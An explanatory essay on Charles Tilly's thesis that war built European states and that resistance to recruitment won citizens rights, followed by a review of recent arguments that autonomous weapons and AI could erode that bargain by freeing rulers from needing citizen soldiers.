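# Charles Tilly's War-Making Thesis and States That Could Fight Without Mass Armies

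## What did Tilly claim about war and the state?

Charles Tilly (1929–2008) was an American sociologist and historian who spent much of his career trying to explain how Europe's states formed. Around the year 1000 the continent held more than a thousand independent principalities, city-states, bishoprics and leagues. By the twentieth century it held about thirty states, nearly all of which taxed, counted, policed and often conscripted the people living in them. Tilly attributed this change to war. Rulers who wanted to survive against their neighbours needed soldiers and money, and the offices they set up to get them grew into the state. Most people know this argument by the slogan "war made the state and the state made war", while scholars call it the war-making thesis or the bellicist thesis.

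Tilly also held that when subjects resisted rulers' demands for their sons and grain, rulers often had to settle with them by granting rights. This claim has interested some writers on AI. If rulers granted rights because they needed people to fight, then an army of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, might free them from the need to concede anything. Whether that follows depends on exactly what Tilly claimed, and he made several claims at different times and with different degrees of confidence.

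### The texts

Tilly (1985) gave the most quotable version of his thesis in a short essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, which compares rulers with racketeers. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He argued that governments often do much the same, since they stir up or invent foreign dangers, and their own troops and tax collectors may be the worst danger their subjects face. He meant the comparison to challenge the idea of a social contract, in which people agree to be governed in return for order, and not to call every general a murderer. He admitted that the argument came with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name".

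Tilly presents the evidence in his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States, AD 990–1990*, which also corrects his earlier work. A 1975 volume he edited on the formation of national states had described a single path from war to extraction and repression to the state. It treated Britain, France and Brandenburg-Prussia as the standard cases and all others as failed or weak copies. "That was wrong", Tilly later wrote, in a passage quoted in van der Linden's *Charles Tilly's Historical Sociology* (2009). The correction is less widely known than the slogan. In 2013, a contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, complained that scholars still reduce Tilly to "more war, more state", which is a plausible reading of his early work on the subject but not of the 1990 book.

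In the third text, the 1995 article "The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere", Tilly turned to the rights and obligations that tie people to a state.

### His terms

In the 1985 essay, Tilly defines a national state as a relatively centralized organization, with distinct offices, whose officials more or less successfully claim control over the main concentrated means of violence in a large, continuous territory. In the book, he defines a state more broadly, as any organization that wields coercion, is distinct from households and kin groups, and takes clear priority in some respects over every other organization in a substantial territory. This broader definition includes city-states and empires, which matters because Tilly wanted to explain why they lost.

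Tilly treated state power as a combination of coercion and capital. *Coercion* is concerted action, threatened or carried out, that commonly causes loss or damage to people or their possessions, where the victims know what is coming. Its instruments include armies, navies and jails. *Capital* means tangible, mobile resources and enforceable claims on them, such as coin, ships, cargoes and bonds that a court will honour. Rulers worked mainly through coercion, while capital tended to accumulate in cities, in the hands of merchants and bankers.

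*Extraction* is how a ruler gets hold of either. Tilly listed it as one of four things that the agents of states do with organized violence:

- War making: eliminating or neutralizing rivals outside the territory.
- State making: doing the same to rivals inside it.
- Protection: doing the same to the enemies of the ruler's clients.
- Extraction: acquiring the means for the other three.

"State making" has a narrow sense in this list. An example is what Cardinal Richelieu began in France in the 1620s, when the crown pulled down the castles of rebel lords and condemned private armies.

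Tilly borrowed some of the economics from the historian Frederic Lane, who thought of governments as selling protection whether or not people wanted it. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 units of money, and can extract 75 from them for that purpose. Lane called the remaining 25 tribute. The amount of tribute a government seeks depends on who owns it. If citizens in general really controlled the government, one would expect its managers to keep both costs and tribute low, while a self-interested monarch would take as much tribute as possible. Tilly added a case Lane had left out, that of a government owned by a dominant class.

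### From rivalry to offices

Tilly's argument starts with competition between rulers. A ruler whose neighbour raises a larger army has to match it or risk losing territory, and after 1400 European rulers sought larger, more permanent and more expensive forces. Few could pay for these out of their own pockets. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their king to live off his own property and to levy taxes only for war, but that arrangement could not last as war became more expensive. A ruler could raise money in the short run by conquering somebody, selling assets or dispossessing the rich, but in the long run he needed lenders and a population he could tax regularly.

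French royal debt shows the scale of war borrowing. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent to continue his war against Charles V. According to figures Tilly collected, the national debt stood at 300 million francs by 1595. By the time Louis XIV died in 1715, war borrowing had pushed it to about 3 billion, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes and spending jumped during wars and seldom fell back to their earlier levels afterward, which economists call a ratchet effect.

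To raise that much money, rulers needed people to assess and collect taxes, keep accounts and deal with those who refused to pay, so extraction produced tax agencies, police forces, courts and treasuries. Building an army also created a military bureaucracy, war industries and, later, schools. Rulers had to crush or buy off local lords who wanted the same revenue. Tilly insisted that nobody set out to build a national state; rulers wanted to beat their rivals, and the institutions were a by-product that remained after the war ended.

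Tilly argued that the size of the state organization war left behind depended on how hard it was to extract the resources, so "more war, more state" is wrong even as a summary of the 1985 essay. His rule was that costlier activities left more organization behind, other things being equal. Brandenburg-Prussia tried to match the armies of much larger neighbours from a small population, and built an immense apparatus that militarized German social life. England fought expensive wars too. During the Napoleonic Wars its taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income, almost three times the French level. But it had a commercial economy, and customs and excise duties are cheap to collect compared with a land tax, so it managed with a relatively small fiscal administration. Stuurman (1995), in *A Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of the 1990 book, cites Thomas Ertman's contrary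 view that highly developed market economies have larger and more sophisticated tax administrations.

### Why the strongest set the pattern

War led rulers to build offices, but Tilly needed a further argument, close to natural selection, to explain why Europe's states came to look alike. States with the greatest coercive means tended to win wars, and total force mattered more than efficiency. A ruler who wasted half his revenue but still fielded the bigger army usually beat a thrifty neighbour with a small one. Winners absorbed losers, and the remaining states had to build comparable forces or find a protector. Either way, the strongest states set the terms of war. Tilly wrote that before the twentieth century, a state that failed to put considerable effort into war was likely to disappear.

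The numbers roughly fit Tilly's thesis. Van der Linden reports his estimate that Europe had about 500 autonomous political units around 1500, with an average population of 124,000. Four centuries later there were 30, with an average of 7.7 million. Tilly thought war was the main cause for most of that time, though dynastic marriages and federations also merged territories. Treaties also mattered, because from 1648, if not before, the victors and the other effective powers met at the end of major wars to bargain over boundaries and over who should rule inside them.

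Critics still think well of this part of the theory. Stuurman, for example, credits Tilly with not assuming that Europe had always been heading toward the modern territorial state. In Tilly's account, several kinds of state were viable for centuries before one of them outfought the rest.

### Three paths

The kind of state a ruler could build depended on the resources available. Russia and Poland followed the *coercion-intensive* path. They had few cities and little money, so rulers took what they needed from peasants by force, usually through landlords who held the peasants in bondage. The Italian city-states and the Dutch Republic followed the *capital-intensive* path, where merchants were strong enough to set conditions. Rulers there rented or bought their military forces with the merchants' money, and the administration stayed small.

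*Capitalized coercion*, the path of France and Britain, combined the two. A territorial monarchy ruled a large rural population and could also draw on cities and credit. Coercion-intensive monarchies had subjects and authority but ran short of capital, while the city-states had capital and good government but too few people. As armies grew, states needed all of these resources, so capitalized coercion prevailed.

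### Who did the fighting

Tilly also divided the thousand years by how rulers got their soldiers. The dates are approximate and vary by region.

In the period Tilly called *patrimonialism*, which lasted until the fifteenth century in much of Europe, tribal forces, feudal levies, town militias and other customary bodies did the fighting. A king took what he needed as tribute or rent from lands he controlled directly. He often went to war with armies that belonged to his lords, who might later use them against him.

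*Brokerage* ran from roughly 1400 to 1700. Rulers hired mercenaries recruited by contractors. They also relied on independent financiers, who lent to the crown and collected its taxes for a profit.

The next phase, *nationalization*, lasted from about 1700 to 1850. Mercenaries had become too expensive for the size of army that rulers now wanted, so rulers raised soldiers at home, by conscription and voluntary enlistment, and brought both the army and the tax system under their own officials. States also moved from indirect rule, in which local magnates governed on the king's behalf, to direct rule, in which the state's own agents dealt with towns and households. This period matters most in arguments about rights, because rulers began to demand large numbers of men from their own populations.

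In the period Tilly called *specialization*, from the mid-nineteenth century to his own day, states kept large national armies, but the military became one branch of government among many. Soldiers fought foreign enemies while police kept order at home. Legislatures gained significant influence over military budgets, and states took on pensions, schooling, regulation and much else.

The book includes a table of men under arms. Some of its entries, in thousands, with the share of the national population in brackets:

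| | 1600 | 1700 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 80 (0.4%) | 400 (2.1%) | 495 (0.9%) |
| Sweden | 15 (1.5%) | 100 (7.1%) | 66 (0.8%) |
| England and Wales | 30 (0.7%) | 292 (5.4%) | 329 (0.6%) |
| Russia | 35 (0.3%) | 170 (1.2%) | 3,663 (1.4%) |

The French army grew fivefold in a century. In 1700, Sweden had an army equal to one in fourteen of its inhabitants, a heavy burden for a poor farming country. France had more soldiers in 1980 than Louis XIV had around 1700, but they made up less than half as large a share of the population. In Sweden and England, the share had fallen much further.

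These percentages divide troops by the home population. Because early armies contained many hired foreigners, the figures for 1600 and 1700 overstate how many of a ruler's own subjects served. The table shows that standing armies were already a heavy burden in 1700, but it omits both world wars, when the mass army was at its peak and the share of men in uniform was far higher than in 1980.

### Two claims

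Almost everything above concerns the growth of organization, and the whole sequence could happen without any ordinary person gaining a right. In the 1985 version, particular classes do gain something, because rulers ally with them and protect them from their rivals in return for loans or help controlling everyone else. In the earlier European cases, these allies were typically landlords, churchmen and the monarch's armed retainers.

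Tilly then drew an implication for ordinary people. When they resisted war making and state making vigorously, he wrote, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions, and courts of appeal. He added that popular action achieved far more when part of the ruling class joined in, as the English gentry did against Charles I. Even in its first short statement, the claim about rights has conditions that the claim about offices does not.

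Critics have also treated the two claims separately. Stuurman accepts a weak form of the first, that war and the local balance of capital and coercion are necessary but not sufficient to explain the main types of European state. He finds Tilly much less convincing on where representative institutions came from.

"War made states" is a claim about organization, since preparing for war left behind treasuries, tax offices and police. "Mobilizing people for war won them rights" is a claim about leverage, because a group can win concessions from a ruler when its refusal would hurt him. War can build a state without winning people rights if the ruler takes recruits by force and meets little effective resistance. With autonomous weapons, someone would still have to pay for the machines and build them, so war could go on making states much as before. But a ruler who no longer needed recruits would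 have lost one reason to make concessions to his subjects, though perhaps not the only one.

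## How did the demand for soldiers and money turn into rights?

Tilly traced rights to popular resistance in his 1985 essay. Ten years later, he worked through the steps in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, with revolutionary France as his main case.

Tilly defined citizenship as a continuing series of transactions between persons and the agents of a state, in which each side has enforceable rights and obligations solely because the persons belong to an exclusive category, the native-born or naturalized. The definition does not assume that anybody agreed to the arrangement. Paying a tax, answering a census and suing in a state court are all such transactions. A pension that a king gives a favourite is not, because it is granted to him personally. Obligations count as much as rights, so conscription is as much a part of citizenship as voting. In *Citizenship, Identity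 and Social History*, his introduction to the volume in which the article appeared, Tilly described citizenship as a set of mutual, contested claims between state agents and categories of people. On this view, people go on arguing about the terms after they are written down.

### From bigger armies to citizenship

Tilly drew the process as a diagram with two rows. In the top row, expanding military activity leads to state expansion, which leads to direct rule. In the bottom row, popular resistance leads to struggle, then to bargaining, and finally to citizenship. Other arrows connect the rows. Tilly explains that rulers' demands provoked the resistance, and that the ways rulers dealt with it created much of the machinery of direct rule.

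In Tilly's typical Western European case, the process began after about 1750, as rulers replaced mercenaries with men from their own populations. They demanded recruits and new taxes, seized goods and restricted trade. Ordinary people, often backed by their patrons, fought these measures with everything from passive resistance to open rebellion. Rulers responded with varying mixtures of repression, persuasion and bargaining.

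All of these responses required officials. If a village sends no recruits, the government can punish it only if it knows who lives there and has someone nearby to make the arrests. A settlement requires an official who can hear the complaint and grant an exemption that the next official will honour. Once the villagers know which office grants exemptions and under what rule, their young men can appeal to that rule. Tilly wrote that intervening, repressing, persuading and bargaining formed the institutions of direct rule "willy-nilly".

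In this account, rights were mostly settlements of disputes between rulers and subjects. Rulers wanted recruits and revenue, and most of their subjects wanted to be left alone. The two sides seldom negotiated a direct exchange of service for a vote, and neither was trying to create citizenship. Tilly traced the identity of "citizen" to "the historical accumulation of continual negotiation" rather than to a deliberate invention or the working out of a principle.

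The diagram leaves out what happens when repression is enough. A ruler who can easily crush a revolt has no obvious reason to bargain, and the lower row would then stop at struggle. Tilly allowed that whom rulers had to satisfy varied. In regions of great noble estates, such as Hungary, they concentrated on co-opting nobles who commanded their own armed forces, while in Holland the bourgeois who already dominated the cities had much more say. But he still claimed that some version of the chain from military activity to citizenship held in every European case. That is a large claim for a short article, particularly since he also says that French conquest helped to spread direct rule across the continent. People who got a new administration from an invading army had not won it by bargaining with their own ruler.

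### Why direct rule mattered

French kings had taxed and borrowed for war long before 1789. Tilly argues that this did not produce citizenship earlier because they ruled indirectly. The crown governed through provincial estates, municipalities, guilds, hereditary military governors, judges who owned their posts, a largely independent church, and thousands of nobles protective of their privileges. Even the intendants, royal agents whom the king could dismiss at will, worked by building their own local networks of clients.

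War did lead the crown to bargain under this system. It sold or leased charters and privileges in return for cash advances, and in Tilly's view Louis XIII and Louis XIV made their rule more indirect in some respects by doing so. But each buyer got a privilege that his neighbours lacked, so a guild that had paid for its charter had good reason to defend it against the rest of the population. Tilly concluded that indirect rule blocks citizenship for everyone outside a small, well-connected elite.

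The idea that war plus resistance produces rights needs qualifying, because the form of the settlement depends on whom the state deals with. Guilds and magnates receive the concessions when the state deals with them, but when its officials deal with each household, the concessions have to be rules that apply to households in general.

Tilly thought it stretched the word to call any French arrangement before 1789 a system of citizenship, but he admitted that the old regime had some precedents for it. French cities recognized classes of members with political and economic rights that other residents lacked. Nobles and priests had rights and duties toward the king as members of their orders. The Estates General, an assembly of the kingdom's orders that rarely met, could be considered a kind of national citizenry. In 1789, a remnant of that assembly turned itself into a national legislature and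 established rights for large numbers of adult men.

The Revolution replaced the intermediaries with a standardized hierarchy running from the national legislature down to the commune, the smallest unit of local government. At first the revolutionaries relied heavily on existing networks of merchants and lawyers. By Napoleon's time the bureaucracy had gained power of its own, and after 1799 Joseph Fouché added an effective national police. According to Tilly, communication and power ran both ways along this hierarchy, so a ploughman could also reach the state, for instance through the state-run courts to which virtually all French people now had access.

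Over the nineteenth century, the French gained wider rights to assemble, associate, strike and campaign in elections. They also became obliged to attend school, serve in the army, answer censuses and pay individually assessed taxes. Unemployment insurance, pensions and family allowances followed in the twentieth century.

### France in 1792 and 1793

The revolutionaries had begun by dividing men into "active" citizens, who could vote because they were independent adult taxpayers of some means, and "passive" citizens, who were excluded as poor, dependent, criminal or homeless. In 1790 they tied the vote to bearing arms by restricting the National Guard, the new citizen militia, to active citizens and making enrolment in it a condition of active citizenship.

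France then went to war with Austria, Sardinia, Prussia, Great Britain, Holland and Spain, all within about a year. By Tilly's dating, new constitutional rules ended the distinction between active and passive citizens in the autumn of 1792. He reports that the revolutionaries justified the change largely by arguing that men liable for military service should have a right to elect the government for which they risked their lives. Wage-earners without property now qualified if they swore to defend the nation and the Constitution, but vagabonds, criminals, servants and women were still excluded. National Guard units also began admitting men without property, because the government needed every patriotic man it could get.

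In March 1793 the French Republic called for a great levy of troops. On 18 March the Austrians defeated its army at Neerwinden, and its commander, General Dumouriez, then defected. Each locality had to supply a quota of men, which it could fill through volunteers, a public election, or a drawing of lots among single able-bodied men. This was not quite conscription, and a man who was picked could still pay someone else to go.

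Seysses, a village about 17 kilometres southwest of Toulouse, was due to choose its recruits on 8 April. That day, a resident named Jean Sautet complained to the attorney-general of the *département* about what he had seen the day before, while waiting for the priest to hear his confession. A crowd carrying sabres and guns had gathered in the street, shouting that people should kill all the "patriots", meaning active supporters and beneficiaries of the revolutionary regime. When the priest went out to send the crowd away, they shouted louder, saying that the government was exposing citizens to the risk of death and so people should exterminate the patriots.

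Sautet blamed the gathering on émigrés and "refractory" priests in hiding. The refractory priests had refused to swear an oath to the new state church, which made clergy civil servants. Sautet was clearly on the government's side, and his is the only account of the crowd that Tilly quotes. But even in this hostile account, the crowd had an understandable grievance. Republican officials were exempt from the levy so they could continue their revolutionary work at home, and Tilly thought this made the demand for service seem even more unjust to everyone else.

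The council of the *département* ordered one of its members, Citizen Goulard, to march on Seysses with at least two hundred National Guards. He was to search for weapons, arrest the refractory priests and the instigators of the riot, and take them to jail in Toulouse. The villagers were to pay for the expedition.

Similar trouble broke out in and around Toulouse. The largest rising took place in the west, in the region that became known as the Vendée, where the call for troops set off a lethal conflict between revolutionaries and counter-revolutionaries. In Languedoc, in the south, Protestants and city-dwellers were likelier to support the regime, but draft resistance was common even in the towns. Resistance continued for years. Drawing on the historian Alan Forrest, Tilly notes that between 1798 and 1805 almost every *département* south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed at least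 30 percent of its conscripts as missing, through desertion or failure to report, compared with only four *départements* north of the line.

### What the order of events implies

France widened the vote in 1792 and ordered the great levy the following March, and the refusal came after both. This order does not fit the simplest version of the bargain, in which men refuse to serve as soldiers until the state gives them the vote. The men of Seysses cannot have won the vote by resisting a levy that the government had not yet ordered.

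There is still a link between military service and suffrage, though. France was already at war when it widened the vote, and reformers argued that men liable to serve should be able to vote. Politicians may have widened the vote because they could see that they would soon need a lot of soldiers. The timing gives this explanation some support. The revolutionaries proclaimed popular sovereignty in 1789 but excluded the poor from voting for the next three years, so principle alone had not been enough to enfranchise them. But the revolutionaries also abolished the monarchy at about the same time as they widened the vote, and a revolution moving left that fast might have enfranchised labourers without a war. The French case alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

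An advance of this kind still differs from a concession that people extract by refusing. If politicians give the vote to men they expect to need, those men don't have to organize or threaten anything. Their leverage can come from that expectation alone, without visible bargaining, which makes it hard for historians to detect.

The vote gave the government a new argument for taking people's sons as soldiers, but many families did not accept it. The revolutionaries called each other "citizen" and treated military service as the test of whether a man deserved the name. Their opponents in Seysses replied that the revolutionaries had invented obligations that upright men should reject. Both sides were arguing about what a citizen owed. Tilly took this as a sign of how much had changed, since no popular movement had organized around that issue before 1789.

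Tilly reports no concession to the resisters in Seysses, only the guards and the bill. The wide male vote did not last. By Tilly's account, it reappeared in 1848 and then survived with minor infringements, though women waited nearly another century. In the decades before 1848, Napoleon conscripted men on an enormous scale. Anyone who thinks mass armies bring political rights promptly has to explain those decades. In Tilly's slower version, quarrels leave behind offices and rules that people later use to claim more. This fits the French record better, but it is harder to prove wrong because it sets no date by which the rights should have arrived.

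### Money and the army's loss of independence

Around Toulouse in 1793, people objected both to the levy and to the new taxes that paid for it. Taxation gives people a different kind of hold on their rulers than recruitment does. An army can march a reluctant man to the front and watch him there, but a government that taxes millions of households has to assess what each one owes and collect it every year, which works much better if most of them pay without resistance. The old monarchy had avoided part of this work by taking cash in advance from financiers and letting them recover it from the public. Once states taxed people individually and needed a legislature to vote the money, taxpayers and their representatives had a say in funding that the army could not do without.

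Tilly saw "a wonderful irony" in the fact that military buildup in Europe generally reduced the military's political independence, when one would expect a bigger army to have more power over the government. He attributed this to how armies were supported and administered. Armies recruited at home could less easily live by preying on their own countrymen, as unpaid mercenaries could by sacking a town, so states created separate systems to house and supply them. These armies came to depend on appropriations from legislatures "that had minds of their own". They were also constrained by civilian bureaucracies in charge of finance, supply, administration and long-range planning, and generals had to apply to a ministry for equipment.

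Tilly gave exceptions to this general pattern. In Iberia and the Balkans, the armed forces kept their autonomy, and citizenship and democracy developed hesitantly or not at all. He did not explain why military buildup had reduced the autonomy of some armies but not these.

Only the point about preying on countrymen concerns who the soldiers are. A legislature that approves the money and a civilian office that runs the supply system would constrain any expensive force, no matter who or what did the fighting.

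### Four conditions of democracy

Tilly defined democracy as broad and relatively equal citizenship, with binding consultation of citizens about officials and policies, and protection of citizens, including minorities, from arbitrary state action. He wanted a definition that required more than elections and a constitution but did not require outcomes such as justice.

Tilly imagined scoring any state from 0 to 1 on each of the four elements. A state that scores 0 on all four is an utter tyranny, and one that scores 1 on all four is a complete democracy. He put the average Western European regime of the mid-1990s at about 0.80 for breadth, 0.80 for equality, 0.75 for consultation and 0.85 for protection. These scores are illustrative, not measured. He scored consultation lowest because administrators have so much freedom to act without asking anyone.

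Tilly then proposed what each element depends on, judging from European experience:

| Element | What it depends on, according to Tilly |
|---|---|
| Broad citizenship | Extensive domestic taxation; broad class coalitions; direct recruitment of large military services from the domestic population |
| Equal citizenship | Creation and expansion of electoral systems; broad class coalitions that include powerholders |
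| Binding consultation | Representation in the assessment and collection of taxes; civilian control of the military; extensive domestic taxation |
| Protection from arbitrary state action | Coalitions between old powerholders and large but relatively powerless groups; civilian control of the military |

Tilly linked military recruitment only to broad citizenship, which he also linked to domestic taxation and class coalitions. Domestic taxation also supports consultation. Tilly contrasted it with revenue that a state draws directly from exports, presumably because a ruler funded by exports has less need to ask residents for anything. Class coalitions also support equality and protection. For example, when bourgeois and workers form an alliance, the stronger partner's old privileges and protections extend to the weaker one. Civilian control of the military supports both consultation and protection.

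Taken at face value, the list weakens the argument that popular government depends on the draft. A state that stopped recruiting soldiers would lose one of the three supports for broad citizenship, but none of the direct supports for equality, consultation or protection.

But Tilly added that all of these conditions "grew up in part as by-products of expanding military activity", as rulers had to bargain with civilians for men and the means of war. The demand for soldiers therefore had indirect effects too. It raised taxes, which gave legislatures their hold over the army, and it gave powerholders a reason to make terms with people below them. Losing that demand might also weaken the other conditions.

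Tilly's propositions don't settle whether broad citizenship would last without military recruitment. "Depends on" could mean that recruitment was needed to create broad citizenship or that it is needed to maintain it, and Tilly did not say which. By-products often outlast their causes. In many countries, for example, the income tax began as a war measure and continued in peacetime. Tilly also drew the propositions from his general knowledge of European history and did not test them. Later researchers have used statistics to test whether mass armies and political rights go together at all.

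Tilly added that a country's starting point affects the kind of democracy it gets. Existing elections, even local or aristocratic ones, gave an impulse toward equality. In countries where war had destroyed the armed forces, consultation and protection became more prominent than broad and equal citizenship. This second case complicates a simple reading of his thesis, because the loss of an army helped democracy in those countries.

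### Citizens without democracy

Tilly warned that the spread of citizenship "by no means guaranteed democracy". Mussolini, Hitler, Franco and Salazar all stressed the bonds of citizenship. On Tilly's scale, a state can score 1 for broad and equal citizenship but 0 for consultation and protection, a combination he called a populist dictatorship. His propositions help explain how such a state could have a mass army. Large-scale recruitment directly affects how many people the state counts as citizens, but whether it listens to them or refrains from jailing them depends mainly on other factors.

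Rulers often used nationalism to win compliance. European rulers made weak efforts to homogenize their populations before the French Revolution and much stronger ones afterwards, through standardized languages, schools, flags, songs and national histories. A government that persuades young men that they belong to the nation may get them to serve without giving them any say over where it sends them. Tilly did not make this last point, but it is a natural objection to the bargain he described, because it suggests that rulers could deal with resistance while conceding less.

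Conscription still gave opponents of a regime a duty they could publicly refuse. When Tilly was writing, young Basques who wanted more autonomy from Spain were dramatizing their cause by refusing to report for military service, a practice called *insumisión*. He listed paying taxes and filing census returns as other duties that opponents could publicly refuse. In a state without conscription, they would lose the first form of protest but could still use the other two.

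Tilly also denied that other countries had to repeat Europe's route. Conquest, decolonization, revolution and war settlements can all temporarily break up a state's authority and let people reorganize it quickly. Twentieth-century reformers could copy Western models and get outside support for them, which nobody could do in 1793. If Tilly is right, some democracies were never based on a bargain over soldiers.

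Tilly was no more confident that democracies would last. Since the Second World War, many African and Latin American countries had gone back and forth between authoritarian and democratic versions of citizenship. In his introduction, Tilly returned to the sociologist T. H. Marshall, who around 1950 had described a progression from civic to political to social rights, presumably culminating in the welfare state. By 1995, Western governments short of money were cutting benefits that people had long thought permanent. Tilly expected globalization to weaken citizenship and democracy wherever it left states less able to keep their commitments to citizens. He did not consider states that could still keep those commitments but no longer needed their citizens to fight.

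## Why do some writers expect automated armies to end the bargain?

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, later took up that case in a March 2014 Quartz essay, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. He argued that the gun had given ordinary people power and that autonomous drones would take it away. The day robot armies become more cost-effective than human infantry, he wrote, "is the day when People Power becomes obsolete".

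A historian, an army officer and several people who study the risks of AI have made similar arguments. Their histories differ, and so do their fears, but most of what they say fits into four steps:

1. Rulers conceded rights because they needed people to fight.
2. Machines will fight as well as people, or better.
3. Rulers will then not need people to fight.
4. Rights that nobody has to grant will decay.

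The argument requires only that governments buy the cheaper army and then respond to their new circumstances. It doesn't depend on an AI system disobeying its owners or a ruler setting out to become a tyrant, so it is harder to dismiss than a story about a robot uprising. Each step can still fail, however.

### From soldiers to votes

The fullest case for the first step is von Knebel's (2026) *Tearing at the Seams*, a literature review published in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. He starts by asking why an elite would give away some of its power. Part of his answer is that elites needed large civilian armies to win wars, and found it easier to raise them when they extended political rights to the men who served.

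He also uses an argument from the economists Ticchi and Vindigni to explain why the concession took the form of a vote. A government may promise its soldiers a share of the country's wealth if they win, but once the war is over it no longer needs them and can break the promise. If soldiers can vote, they can punish a government that does this, which makes the promise easier to believe.

Von Knebel thinks elites shared power partly because they needed soldiers, but also because economic equality was growing and educated workers were becoming more valuable. He concludes that automated labour and inequality threaten democracy more than automated armies do.

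Harold James, a historian at Princeton, made the argument more briefly in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He wrote that both world wars led governments to extend voting rights because they had to reward soldiers and their families for their sacrifices. Classical liberals had also held that a state should not ask people to die for it unless they had some say in how it was run. But now that states fight through technology, James wrote, "power is moving away from the people again".

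Among the main statements of the argument, only Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build directly on Tilly. Neither James nor von Knebel cites him. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about how people could lose influence over their societies without a sudden AI takeover. They cite Tilly's 1990 book for the claim that states developed more inclusive institutions because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. For example, they say, a state that needed a motivated army drawn from the general population had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

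Like Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues discuss both the state's need for soldiers and the rights citizens gained, but they mostly leave out the resistance that, for Tilly, connected the two.

In *The future of war is the future of society*, a 2025 follow-up to his Quartz essay, Smith cites Tilly only for the claim that war produced bureaucracies and tax collectors. His argument about freedom rests on a looser story about weapons. He says that around 1400, a farmer with a gun and two weeks of training could shoot down a warrior-nobleman who had trained all his life, and that military success then depended more and more on motivating large numbers of ordinary people.

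In *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Major Bradley Craycraft, a US Army strategist, begins instead with the English longbowmen who defeated the French knights at Agincourt in 1415. A knight took about fourteen years to train and consumed the revenue of an entire manor, so kings could rarely risk losing many of them. When cheap weapons made commoners deadlier than knights, kings needed commoners to fight and had to offer them rights and a shared national identity in return. He writes that "the mass army essentially created modern citizenship".

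*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, lists the gunpowder story among three standard explanations for the rise of democracy. The others are that people pay higher taxes to a state they regard as their own, and that elections let a movement take power without winning a civil war. One reader replied that longbows, pikes and gunpowder had challenged cavalry since about 1200, and convincingly by 1500, and asked, "so then where was the democracy?"

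This is a good objection to the stories about guns and longbows, in which the cause comes centuries before the effect. It is weaker against Tilly, who dated the bargaining that led to citizenship mostly to the period after 1750, when states recruited at home. The first step is therefore easier to defend by starting from recruitment than from the weapon.

### Machines that replace soldiers

Smith bases the second step on cost. Tanks, bombers and artillery can destroy infantry, but they are so expensive that large numbers of men with cheap rifles can still wear down a rich country. He gives the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. Infantry remains useful because people are cheap to arm and easy to train. If autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry "at any scale", as Smith thought they might, infantry loses that advantage. He later added that soldiers get more expensive as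 a country gets richer, because they could earn more in other work and society places a higher value on their lives.

Smith's follow-up describes the war in Ukraine as complete vindication. He quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reported that drones were causing most daily casualties and that drones and artillery together covered a zone reaching 20 to 25 kilometres from the forward troops. But Smith also says that people still piloted the drones, and according to Kofman, Ukraine's casualties had shifted from infantry towards drone operators, supply troops and others in supporting roles. The war therefore supports Smith's claim that drones can displace the rifleman, but in 2025 many soldiers had changed jobs rather than become unnecessary. The political argument holds only if soldiers become unnecessary, which depends on how many pilots, mechanics and drivers a drone force still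 has to recruit.

A democratic government might keep a human army because it valued the tie with its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make that choice harder to sustain, since a country that relied on people for defence could be at a disadvantage against one that gave more of the work to AI. Tilly's account of how states came to look alike supports this expectation. Rulers once had to recruit their subjects to keep up with neighbouring states, and if automated armies win wars, the same pressure would push rulers to stop recruiting them.

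The third step is stated too strongly, and several of these writers are more careful. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace the whole defence workforce in the near term, though he expects them to reduce governments' reliance on it. He writes that in an age of automated warfare, "enfranchisement as compensation for conscription will become obsolete". *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, another LessWrong post, concedes that no dictator will personally command a completely robotic army, because the machines will still need supply chains, maintenance and organization. The post warns that when a government needs far fewer people, fewer people can constrain it by refusing to cooperate.

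This weaker version is easier to defend, but it changes the conclusion. Leverage would pass to the people the military still needed, and much would depend on how many of them there were. A reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argued that democracy arises when the best soldiers are a trained class, rich and educated enough to make demands and so large that rulers need a vote to find out how to please it. He said interchangeable, untrained peasants had never been the source of democracy, and gave the heavy infantry of Athens as his example of a class that was. Another reader thought the oarsmen of the Athenian navy, who generally came from the middle and lower classes, were a better example.

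On this view, the outcome depends on who becomes the decisive fighter in the next wars. If it is a young engineer with a drone, governments will have to keep a fairly large class of people willing to serve, but if it is an executive whose company owns a frontier AI model, they may have to please only a few companies and several thousand engineers. Neither reader offers more than a few examples, but they are right that even an army that needs far fewer people can still need too many for a government to ignore.

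### Why the rights would decay

The fourth step matters most for countries that are already democracies, and these writers have the least evidence for it. Von Knebel at least treats it as a separate problem. After explaining why democracies arose, he asks why they lasted even though governments' need for soldiers rises and falls. He answers that they had stronger economies, better results in war, and better information for making decisions than their rivals. He fears that AI could erode all three advantages. If elites also stopped needing citizens in factories and armies, the vote could become a "purely costly endeavor" for them. He thinks elites might still provide basic services to keep the population content, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such regimes could be very stable.

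Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual change in which people go on voting, but politicians rely on AI for advice and officials rely on it to carry out policy. The government then needs voters' cooperation less, so it faces "less cost to rolling back civil liberties". They compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or other outside revenue instead of taxes and can therefore give their citizens less attention. Smith made the same comparison in 2014, citing Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran.

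Rentier states are the best evidence these writers have that a government's independence from its people reduces their influence. But these states illustrate independence from taxpayers, not from soldiers, and it is unclear whether taxes on AI profits would work like oil revenue. Many oil monarchies also never had broad political rights, so they don't show people losing them. Von Knebel does cite research finding that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule, which is closer to the loss of influence these writers expect.

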